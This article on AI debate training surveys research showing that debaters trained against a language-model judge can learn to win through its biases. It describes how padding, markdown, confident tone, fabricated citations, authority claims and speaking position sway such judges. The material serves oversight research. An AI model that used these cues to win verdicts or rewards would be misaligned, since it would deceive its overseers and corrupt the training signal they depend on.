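# How AI debaters trained against a language-model judge exploit the judge's biases

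## How debate training works and what counts as exploiting a judge

Debate is a way to train language models on questions where the trainer has no record of the right answer. Researchers hope it will help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that the supervisor could not check alone. Two players, usually copies of one model, argue about an answer, and a judge, usually a weaker model, reads the argument and picks a winner. The training algorithm then changes the players so that they win more often, but a player can win for bad reasons, such as by exploiting the judge's biases.

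Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a coat that goes up 20 percent in price and then down 20 percent ends at its old price. One says no and shows why in a line: a price of 100 rises to 120, and the 20 percent cut then takes off 24, leaving 96. The other says yes, at five times the length. It claims that equal and opposite percentage changes cancel, calls this a settled principle of commercial arithmetic, accuses its opponent of the beginner's mistake of switching the base halfway through, and says there is no room for reasonable doubt. The judge sides with the longer, more confident answer, although none of the extra text bears on the calculation.

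This example is invented, and a current judge model would probably get it right. The judge would be much less reliable on a competition problem that it cannot solve unaided. The verdict also sets the reward, so after a wrong verdict, the next update makes the model a little more likely to write the way the winner wrote.

### One training step

A Google DeepMind team, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. One pass through their loop goes like this:

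1. The system draws a problem. A reference answer exists, but the debate reward never uses it.
2. The model, in the role of "Alice", reasons in private and then writes a visible solution. The same model, in the role of "Bob", reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads all the visible text and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does so eight times, independently.
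4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25, less any penalty for bad formatting or an overlong critique.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Alice and Bob share those weights. The judge's weights never change.

The algorithm assigns credit to individual turns by picking one turn at random, holding everything before it fixed, sampling several versions of that turn and playing each one out to a verdict. Only those versions contribute to the update. If one critique of a given solution turns six votes against Alice and another turns three, the update favours the first, whatever the judge's reasons for preferring it.

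Other teams use preference learning in place of reinforcement learning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, took two speeches, $y_0$ and $y_1$, for the same side of the same question. They set each speech's reward $r$ to the confidence in that side which they expected the judge to have at the end of the debate, and trained the model to prefer $y_0$ with probability

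$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and γ is a constant that sets how sharply the preference follows the gap in reward. A speech that leaves the judge much more confident pulls the model strongly towards itself, and a near tie hardly moves it.

Both kinds of training are expensive, so several studies use best-of-N instead. The model writes N arguments, a judge or a substitute scores them, and the experimenter keeps the top one. The research group Arcadia Alignment treats the result as a sign of how training would change the model, though selection can only find arguments that the model already writes occasionally.

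### Who earns what

In assigned-side debate, the experimenter gives each debater one of two answers to defend, and a debater does better the more the judge favors its side. One of the answers is wrong by design, so one debater in every debate can succeed only by making a false answer look true. Arnesen and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters could read the stories, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with best-of-N sampling and no reinforcement learning.

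In proposer-critic debate, the form used in the DeepMind loop, the proposer chooses its own answer. The proposer earns reward when the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns reward when the judge rejects it. The proposer is therefore never assigned a false answer to defend, but the critic can earn a high reward only by getting the answer rejected, even when it is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a version in which the critic may agree with the proposer, which makes it more of a checker than an advocate. They measured how well judges labelled answers and did not train the debaters.

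In consultancy, a single model argues to the judge without an opponent and earns reward when the judge agrees. In the assigned version, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. In the open version, it picks its own answer, which is close to ordinary training from AI feedback, where a model writes an answer and a judge scores it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. Training on such a judge's reward would reinforce the consultant's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

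Part of the problem is that judges tend to agree with what they are told. Before any consultancy training, the off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge that Arnesen and colleagues tried agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The judge must have accepted at least 44 percent of the wrong cases, even if it accepted every correct one. The researchers fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts before using it.

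### The original case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method with a human judge. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements until the judge decides who wins, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, the debate is unnecessary because the opening answer is the useful output.

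"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every pro and con of each destination, because each agent looks for the weakest point in the other's case. A single line of argument between strong players can therefore stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments.

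Debate training rests on an empirical claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who lies loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training to win becomes training to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would then tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. By analogy with complexity theory, they also proved that a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. Without a debate, such a judge can directly check only the answers to problems in NP, which is thought to be a far smaller class. However, the judge in that theorem is an algorithm chosen to fit the problem and can't be swayed by confident prose, so the theorem doesn't cover judges that can be.

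Irving and colleagues concede in their paper that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous, and they ask whether people simply accept what they already believe. OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), also lists biased judges among the ways the method could fail. Irving and colleagues rejected the obvious fix, rewarding both agents for honesty, because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the agents could collude on lies that sound consistent. Instead, the reward depends only on the judge's verdict. An agent is rewarded for persuading the judge by any means, and the hope is that sound refutation will be the most effective.

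Assigned-side debate also loses one of the paper's reasons for optimism. In the original game, no player has to lie, because both agents may argue for the same answer.

### Bias, exploitation and plain error

A judge bias is a systematic effect on the verdict of some feature that has no bearing on which answer is right, such as the order of the arguments or how certain they sound. The clean way to detect one is to plant the feature on the right side and on the wrong side in turn. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this for human judges with 68 model-written debates about detective stories whose culprits were known. They rewrote the speeches of one side to be wordier, say, or heavier with jargon. Sometimes that side was accusing the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6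 percentage points on average. (They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the figure describes styles picked for their effect.)

Those debaters were told to use the styles. Exploitation, or judge hacking, is behaviour that a debater learns through reward and that wins verdicts through the judge's bias or error rather than better reasons. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to human judges, whose prior beliefs a debater could learn to exploit.

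Exploitation is learned, so it makes sense to measure it as a change during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models trained against a judge with no opponent, counts wrong answers of a given type that the judge accepts. It registers exploitation only when their share of all outputs is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row, so mistakes the judge already made before training don't count. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, also without an opponent, reports the typical symptom: judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than four points in any of 12 conditions. This contrast is slightly weaker evidence of exploitation than it seems, because the same recipe raised accuracy little even when it rewarded correct answers. The larger model gained only 5.4 points,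 and the smaller showed no detectable gain.

Honest persuasion also changes verdicts. A critic who points out a division by zero in the fourth line of a proof may change every vote, and that is debate working as intended. Whether a debater has exploited the judge depends on how it won, even if the verdict is correct. A debater with the right answer may win by padding it, which is exploitation under the definition. A score computed only from verdicts would miss this because the verdict matches the answer key.

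A judge also makes random errors. If it is sampled twice on one transcript, it may give different verdicts, which is why the DeepMind team averages eight. This noise slows learning, but unlike a bias, it doesn't consistently push the debaters towards a particular style of argument over many debates.

In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. When the pixels were random, it got 59.4 percent right, and its errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9. The liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The players chose pixels by search, without training, yet the liar's wins were still concentrated where the judge was weakest. This may be partly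 due to the rules, which let players reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

### Scoring the judge against an answer key

When an answer key exists, a verdict on a proposed answer has four possible outcomes. The judge can accept a correct answer (true positive, TP), accept a wrong one (false positive, FP), reject a wrong one (true negative, TN) or reject a correct one (false negative, FN).

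Elasky and colleagues say that false positives teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. This holds when only the proposer is being trained. When a critic is trained too, each false negative also rewards the critic for persuading the judge to reject a correct answer.

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the key, (TP + TN) divided by the total. It can hide a great deal when most answers are right, so Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in their 2026 experiments:

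$$\text{MCC} = \frac{(TP \times TN) - (FP \times FN)}{\sqrt{\text{accepted} \times \text{right} \times \text{wrong} \times \text{rejected}}}$$

The square root contains four totals: answers the judge accepted (TP + FP), answers that are correct according to the answer key (TP + FN), answers that are wrong according to the key (FP + TN), and answers the judge rejected (FN + TN).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the key, and 0 means no better than chance. Here are two invented checkpoints from one training run, with 100 answers at each:

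| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 48 | 76 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 32 | 4 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judge correlation (MCC) | 0.59 | 0.22 |

For the late checkpoint the numerator is 76 × 4 − 16 × 4 = 240 and the denominator is √(92 × 80 × 20 × 8) ≈ 1,085, which gives 0.22. Accuracy is unchanged, but the judge now accepts four in five wrong answers, up from one in five. It would also score 80 percent if it accepted every answer. The proposer has improved at the task, from 60 right answers to 80, so real progress and exploitation can occur together.

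Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in MCC during training. MCC falls both when a proposer gets wrong answers accepted and when a critic gets right ones rejected. It is only a proxy for exploitation, because it can also fall for other reasons. If the judge in the table had kept accepting 80 percent of right answers and rejecting 80 percent of wrong ones, as it did early in training, MCC would still have fallen to 0.51 because the mix of answers changed. The wrong answers that remain late in training may also be subtler, and would then mislead the judge more often even if the debaters had learned no tricks. A steep fall in MCC is good evidence that something has gone wrong with the verdicts, but finding out whether and how the debaters caused it requires reading the transcripts.

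## The biases of language-model judges and how large they are

A debater can exploit only the biases its judge has. Researchers have measured most of these outside debate, in a simpler setting where the judge reads two answers to one question and picks the better one. The experimenter changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and has the judge choose again.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a standard set of tests, CALM, which covers 12 biases. A language model makes many of the changes, for example by lengthening an answer without adding information. The main score is the robustness rate (RR), the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change.

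Because judges also make random errors, a low robustness rate may be mostly noise. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice and reported the excess,

$$E = \text{CR} - \text{RR},$$

where CR is the share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition. If a judge keeps 95 of 100 verdicts on repetition and 85 after the answers swap places, the excess is 10 in 100. They also planted cues such as padding on the better answer as well as the worse one. CALM padded only the worse answer, and there a judge that dislikes padding looks robust.

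### Position

To isolate position bias, the experimenter shows the judge the same two answers in both orders and checks whether it picks the same one each time, as an unbiased judge would. A judge that always favours the first slot changes its answer when the order is reversed.

Position bias used to be large. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. None of the five judges from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) exceeded chance by more than 6 per 100.

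Raw consistency figures look worse. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on 87 percent of 500 pairs, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 80 percent. But the verdicts that differed include random changes. On a comparable set of prompts, the 2026 judges above changed 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts even when the answers stayed in the same order.

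*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges in runs from April to June 2025. One test put identical answers in both slots and let the judge declare a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second, and it stayed within 0.04 of zero for every judge. The judges therefore had no overall lean towards either slot, but they could still be sensitive to order if they favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. On 400 ordinary pairs, GPT-4o declared 14 ties when it saw each pair in one order. The number rose to 83 when Soumik ran both orders and counted a pair as a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed.

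The usual correction for position bias is order-swapping, in which the judge reads the pair of answers twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts agree, the verdict stands. If they disagree, the result is a tie. When the judge returns a probability, the experimenter can average the two probabilities, which cancels the bias because each answer appears once in each position.

Soumik attributes the decline in position bias to better instruction tuning but did not test this. One result suggests that the improvement is fragile. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option and write no text. All eight had a position bias, including two built on Qwen3.8-27B, which shows almost none as an ordinary judge. The prompt told every model to ignore the order. The experiment cannot separate the effect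 of fine-tuning from that of omitting a written explanation, but either could matter in debate training, where some teams fine-tune the judge and use its confidence as the reward.

### Length

The test for length bias pads an answer without adding content. Soumik used 50 questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words) with more elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so +1 means that the judge always picks the longer. (In 16 of the 50 pairs the "expansion" came out shorter than the original, so the scoring goes by actual length.)

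A judge could favour long answers because they are usually more complete. As a control, Soumik cut copies of 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length. The full answers were better than the shortened copies, and every judge preferred them at least 88 percent of the time.

The table gives the scores on padded answers under three prompts: a plain one, one requiring step-by-step reasoning, and a "combined" one requiring reasoning and scores on five criteria, in both orders. The last column comes from a related test that presented the same content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose.

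| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, reasoning | Padding, combined | Markdown, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

With the plain prompt, three judges favour length, Claude leans towards brevity, and GPT-4o is near neutral. The samples are small, and Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so I would read it as no clear preference either way.

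The prompt affects a judge's bias almost as much as the choice of model does. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o went from being neutral on padding to favouring it about as much as Gemini Flash does. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may make the longer answer look more thorough.

The preference for markdown was larger than the preference for length in every judge except Llama, where the two were about equal. Because the markdown preference could reflect a real gain in readability, two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the same pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs, which suggests that the choice was close to arbitrary for human readers.

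Newer judges seem to penalize padding. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer in each pair, and all five of the 2026 judges they tested switched to the other answer often enough for the researchers to call it a bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, rewarded padding. I'm not sure "bias" is the right word, because both answers in each pair were correct and the better one was better because it was clearer, so padding may have removed its advantage. It isn't clear that judges that also read images penalize padding too. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them more vulnerable to padding than to position.

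The best evidence on what causes these biases concerns training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, studied preference models, which learn to predict which of two responses people prefer. The researchers exaggerated one feature of a response at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and the models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60 percent of cases. These features had a slightly negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12 on average) but a clearly positive one with the labels of a strong reward model (+0.36). Fine-tuning on examples that break the link between feature and preference cut the average skew from 20.5 to 10.0 percent. Changing the data can therefore reduce the bias, though this does not prove that the original data created all of it.

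### Corrections and their side effects

Soumik tested nine ways of running a judge on two benchmarks. MT-Bench consists of ordinary chatbot answers with human preferences, and 24 percent of the human labels in the sample are ties. LLMBar is an adversarial benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that match the benchmark's label.

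| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Order-swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Order-swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
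| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined method helped Claude, Flash and Llama. Order-swapping alone clearly helped only Flash. Differences below about four points could be chance.

On LLMBar, order-swapping lowered accuracy for all five judges, and the drop was statistically significant for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama. Much of the drop comes from how ties are scored. If a judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, swapping produces a tie. LLMBar counts ties as errors because one answer is always better. Swapping can also turn wrong verdicts into ties, but these still count as errors. If the verdict set the reward in debate training, a tie would give both sides the same reward, which would waste the debate but would not favor the wrong side.

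Claude scored highest on LLMBar when told to reason step by step, 13 points above its result with the plain prompt. This instruction also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro. But it made GPT-4o favour padding, so anyone who adopts it to fix one bias needs to measure the others again. A scoring rubric by itself had little effect on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's LLMBar score by eight points.

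### Confidence and authority

To isolate confidence bias, the experimenter writes plain, hedged and confident versions of one answer. The versions state the same facts and differ only in phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that".

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how certain or hedged wording affects judges, using 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judges saw a reference answer and decided whether the candidate answer was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7 percent of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, 91.2 percent when they sounded certain and 73.7 percent when they hedged. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0 percent on plain answers to 47.8 percent on hedged ones. Hedging made these judges more likely to reject correct answers even though they could see the reference answer, while sounding certain helped little.

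Some of the hedges were so strong ("I cannot provide a definitive answer, but") that a strict judge might read them as declining to answer. Human judges didn't, and their accuracy was 87.3 percent on plain and certain answers and 87.0 percent on hedged ones, with 100 answers in each group. Hedging mattered less when GPT-4o had to choose between two answers. GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3 percent of the time when both were plain, and 90.3 percent when the correct one was hedged and the wrong one sounded certain.

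Hedging can lower a candidate's rating more when the judge has to rate competence. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a Llama 70B model assessed job interviews with identical technical content and rated 7 of 11 confident candidates as having at least a basic understanding, but only 2 of 11 hedging ones. The judging prompt also changes the size of the effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one candidate answer more assertive and found that outcomes moved towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt. The shift was at most 2 points under the most resistant prompt and 8 to 14 points under the most susceptible one.

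Hedging rarely misleads strong recent judges on factual questions. Yin and colleagues tested judges on 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions, making the wrong answers assertive and the right ones tentative. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0 percent of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent. Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the unmodified answers, but it cannot exceed 100 percent, so the wording lowered Claude's accuracy by at most one point and that of the other two by at most eight.

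Claims of authority had a much larger effect. When the wrong answers came with fabricated citations, named institutions and scholarly jargon, accuracy was 78.8 percent for Claude, 71.2 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0 percent for Gemma, which is close to chance. The questions came from the same source as those in the confidence test, so ignorance of the answers probably doesn't explain Gemma's result.

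Lukassen and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that their judges penalized answers with invented citations. Adding one to the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66 to 81 percent, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41 percent. The ordinary 2026 judges were also less likely to choose the better answer when it carried a citation. The two studies may differ because a reference added to an otherwise unchanged answer looks suspicious, and some of these were implausible, whereas Yin and colleagues rewrote the whole answer in a scholarly voice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it matters for debate because a debater can choose how to present its sources.

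A judge can recognise a fabricated citation and still be swayed by it. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to review its own verdicts for authority bias, it corrected only 28 of its 106 errors. It typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Warning Claude before its first reading corrected 62.

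Access to evidence does not always prevent bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that used tools to check a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It then failed the run because an "expert" had falsely told it in a note to expect problems. The judge gave the run a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. This single illustrative case shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

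### Self-preference

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. A strong model usually writes better answers than a weak one, and an accurate judge should rate them higher. To detect whether a judge is biased toward its own answers, researchers compare its verdicts on them with other judges' verdicts on the same answers.

Ye and colleagues compared the scores that models gave their own answers with the scores other models gave those answers. GPT-4-Turbo scored its own answers 9 percent higher than the other models did, GPT-4o 8 percent higher and Claude 3.5 5 percent higher. ChatGPT scored its own 17 percent lower. However, this measure doesn't separate a model's bias toward its own answers from how harshly or generously it scores all answers.

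Head-to-head comparisons avoid that problem because every win for one answer is a loss for another. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers. Self-ratings ranged from 38 percent below the other judges' average (GPT-4o) to 90 percent above it (GLM-4-Flash, a small Chinese model). GPT-4o underrates itself on this measure but overrates itself on the other, which is a good reason not to quote a single number for a model's self-preference.

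Both methods treat the other judges as the standard, but most of those judges may share a bias, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If nine judges score long answers higher and the tenth both writes and prefers short ones, the tenth will seem to favour itself even if it is the only fair judge. Researchers can run a cleaner test on questions with an answer key. They can count how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one, and compare that with how often unrelated judges pick the same wrong answer from the same pair.

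Favouritism can also extend to relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had one model write answers to 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned a smaller "student" model on them, and then used the first model as a judge of the student. They did the same with a second model and its student, and let both judges compare the two students. Write WR(*i*, *j*) for the win rate of model *i*'s student before judge *j*. The preference leakage score is

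$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right),$$

where AVG(*i*, *j*) is the student's average win rate over the two judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40 percent when Gemini judges. Each student then does 20 percent better before its own teacher than it does on average, and the score is 20 percent.

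For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 the score was 24 percent with one kind of student and 28 percent with another. For Llama 3.3 and Gemini it was 16 and 22 percent, and for GPT-4o and Llama about zero. The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's output | 19.3% and 22.3% |
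| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score doesn't prove favouritism by itself, because it would also be positive if GPT-4o's student were better and only GPT-4o could detect this. The evidence about style is harder to explain that way. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing formatting habits instead lowered it to 9.8 percent.

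Recognition does not seem to explain leakage, although earlier work had suggested that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. When the judges were asked to identify their own students' answers, they were right only 30 to 53 percent of the time, around or below chance. A small text classifier told the three students apart with 82 percent accuracy, so there were detectable differences between their answers, and the judges may have liked these features without recognising whose they were. Yin and colleagues found a compatible result in a different task, where telling Claude that a verdict under review was its own, rather than another model's, changed its accuracy by less than one point.

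Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on questions without a single standard answer, such as writing tasks. It was 23.6 percent, the figure in the table, when the student copied the judge's answers, and 5.2 percent after one round of preference learning from the judge's choices. Debate training is closer to preference learning, but it runs for much longer.

When one model plays both sides of a debate, the judge cannot favour either side for its authorship, but it can still favour the side that writes more like the judge. This could happen in the DeepMind loop, where the debaters and judge are all from the Gemini 2.5 series, although the loop uses mathematical questions, the kind on which leakage was weakest.

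### Judges reading debates

All these tests use pairs of answers, whereas a debate is longer and includes replies. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human debates from debate.org and asked who had won. They scored the answers against the audience vote, which records who convinced people, not who was right. GPT-4 matched the vote in 86 percent of debates and GPT-3.5 in 82 percent. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates themselves and matched the vote in 77 and 79 percent.

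Researchers looking for biases built a balanced set of 1,300 debates in which each side spoke last equally often and won equally often. An unbiased judge should then pick the "pro" side about as often when it speaks last as when it speaks first. GPT-3.5 picked the pro side 61 percent of the time when that side spoke last and 33 percent when it spoke first. GPT-4 picked it 55 and 45 percent of the time, respectively.

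Both models also favoured the side named second in the final instruction, and they preferred a debater called "B" to one called "A", and "−1" to "1". In a small trial, asking GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before deciding seemed to replace one bias with another that favoured the pro side. These models are long out of date, and the position results above suggest that their successors would do better. I would still not assume that the advantage of the last word has gone. The closing speaker can make points that nobody answers, and swapping the order of the speeches cannot remove this advantage, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it replies to. The experimenter would have to rerun the debate with the other side closing.

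A small experiment on grade-school mathematics also gives a little evidence of self-preference in debates. Seven models faced one another in single-turn debates before four judges, and the experimenters computed a rating for each debater under each judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first when it was its own judge. Under the Llama 2 7B judge, the larger Llama 2 13B ranked first. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, and both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last.

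The rankings suggest that judges favor models from their own family, but the pattern is inconsistent. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each ranked themselves fifth of seven, and GPT-4o ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Weak Llama judges may have ranked GPT-4o last because they prefer familiar text or because they couldn't follow a stronger model's argument, and the ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

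### What varies between judges

The size and direction of a bias can both vary between judges, and the direction does vary for length. A judge that resists most biases can still be vulnerable to a particular one. Of the six models in the tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude 3.5 resisted most biases best, but it was the most easily swayed by a claim that most people preferred one of the answers.

The set of vulnerable comparisons varies much less. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each prompt flips a verdict, separately for decision models and for the 2026 language-model judges, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95. Close calls were the most vulnerable. The planted cues flipped 30 percent of the verdicts that decision models had originally given with a probability below 0.6, but 3 percent of those given with a probability above 0.9. An emotional tone and a citation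 on the better answer also overturned confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent, and the 2026 judges were no more resistant to tone than those of 2024. Some of this effect may be a fair response to lost clarity, since the rewriting could have changed more than the tone.

Debate is meant for questions that the judge finds hard, so close calls will be common. A cue can also move the judge's probability without changing the verdict. For four of the cues, including position and citations, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. A test that counts only changed verdicts would miss those shifts, but a debater scored on the judge's confidence would be rewarded for them.

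## How a judge's bias becomes a way to win

A debater can exploit a bias only if something it writes changes how the bias affects the judge's decision. The small model below shows which biases meet that condition and how much they could reduce the judge's accuracy. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to trained debaters.

### A model of one verdict

Suppose that one debater defends the true answer and the other, the liar, defends a false one. Let *P* be the chance that the judge picks the true side. The log-odds of that event are the logarithm of *P* divided by 1 − *P*, so 0 means an even chance and positive numbers favour the truth. The model sets

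$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = t + w\,(s_T - s_F) + p.$$

The truth advantage *t* is how much the better evidence sways the judge toward the true side. The terms $s_T$ and $s_F$ measure how much the true and false sides use some persuasive style, and *w* is the weight the judge gives that style. The position term *p* is positive when the true side is in the position the judge favors and negative when the false side is.

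Suppose the truth advantage is 1 and position has no effect. If both debaters write plainly, the judge is right 73 percent of the time. If only the dishonest debater uses a style worth 1.5 (the weight times the difference in style), the log-odds of a correct verdict fall to −0.5 and accuracy falls to 38 percent, which is worse than chance. If the honest debater copies the style, the two style terms cancel and accuracy returns to 73 percent.

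| Judge accuracy | Liar writes plainly | Liar uses the style |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater writes plainly | 73% | 38% |
| Honest debater uses the style | 92% | 73% |

Each debater does better with the style, whatever its opponent does. The reward for it also doesn't depend on who is right. The honest debater's log-odds of winning are the expression above, and the liar's are the same expression with every sign reversed:

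$$-t + w\,(s_F - s_T) - p.$$

One more unit of a debater's own style adds *w* to that debater's log-odds of winning, whether the debater is honest or lying. A small increase in style therefore raises the chance of winning by *w* × *P*(1 − *P*) per unit, which is the same for both sides because one side's chance is *P* and the other's is 1 − *P*. If one debater has a 73 percent chance of winning, a change of wording worth 0.1 in log-odds gains either debater about two percentage points. A large increase can help one side more. If neither debater uses the style yet, adopting it fully raises the liar's chance by 35 points and the honest debater's by 19, but the figures swap if the opponent already uses it. The training algorithm therefore reinforces the style in both roles, and that part of the reward carries no information about which answer was true.

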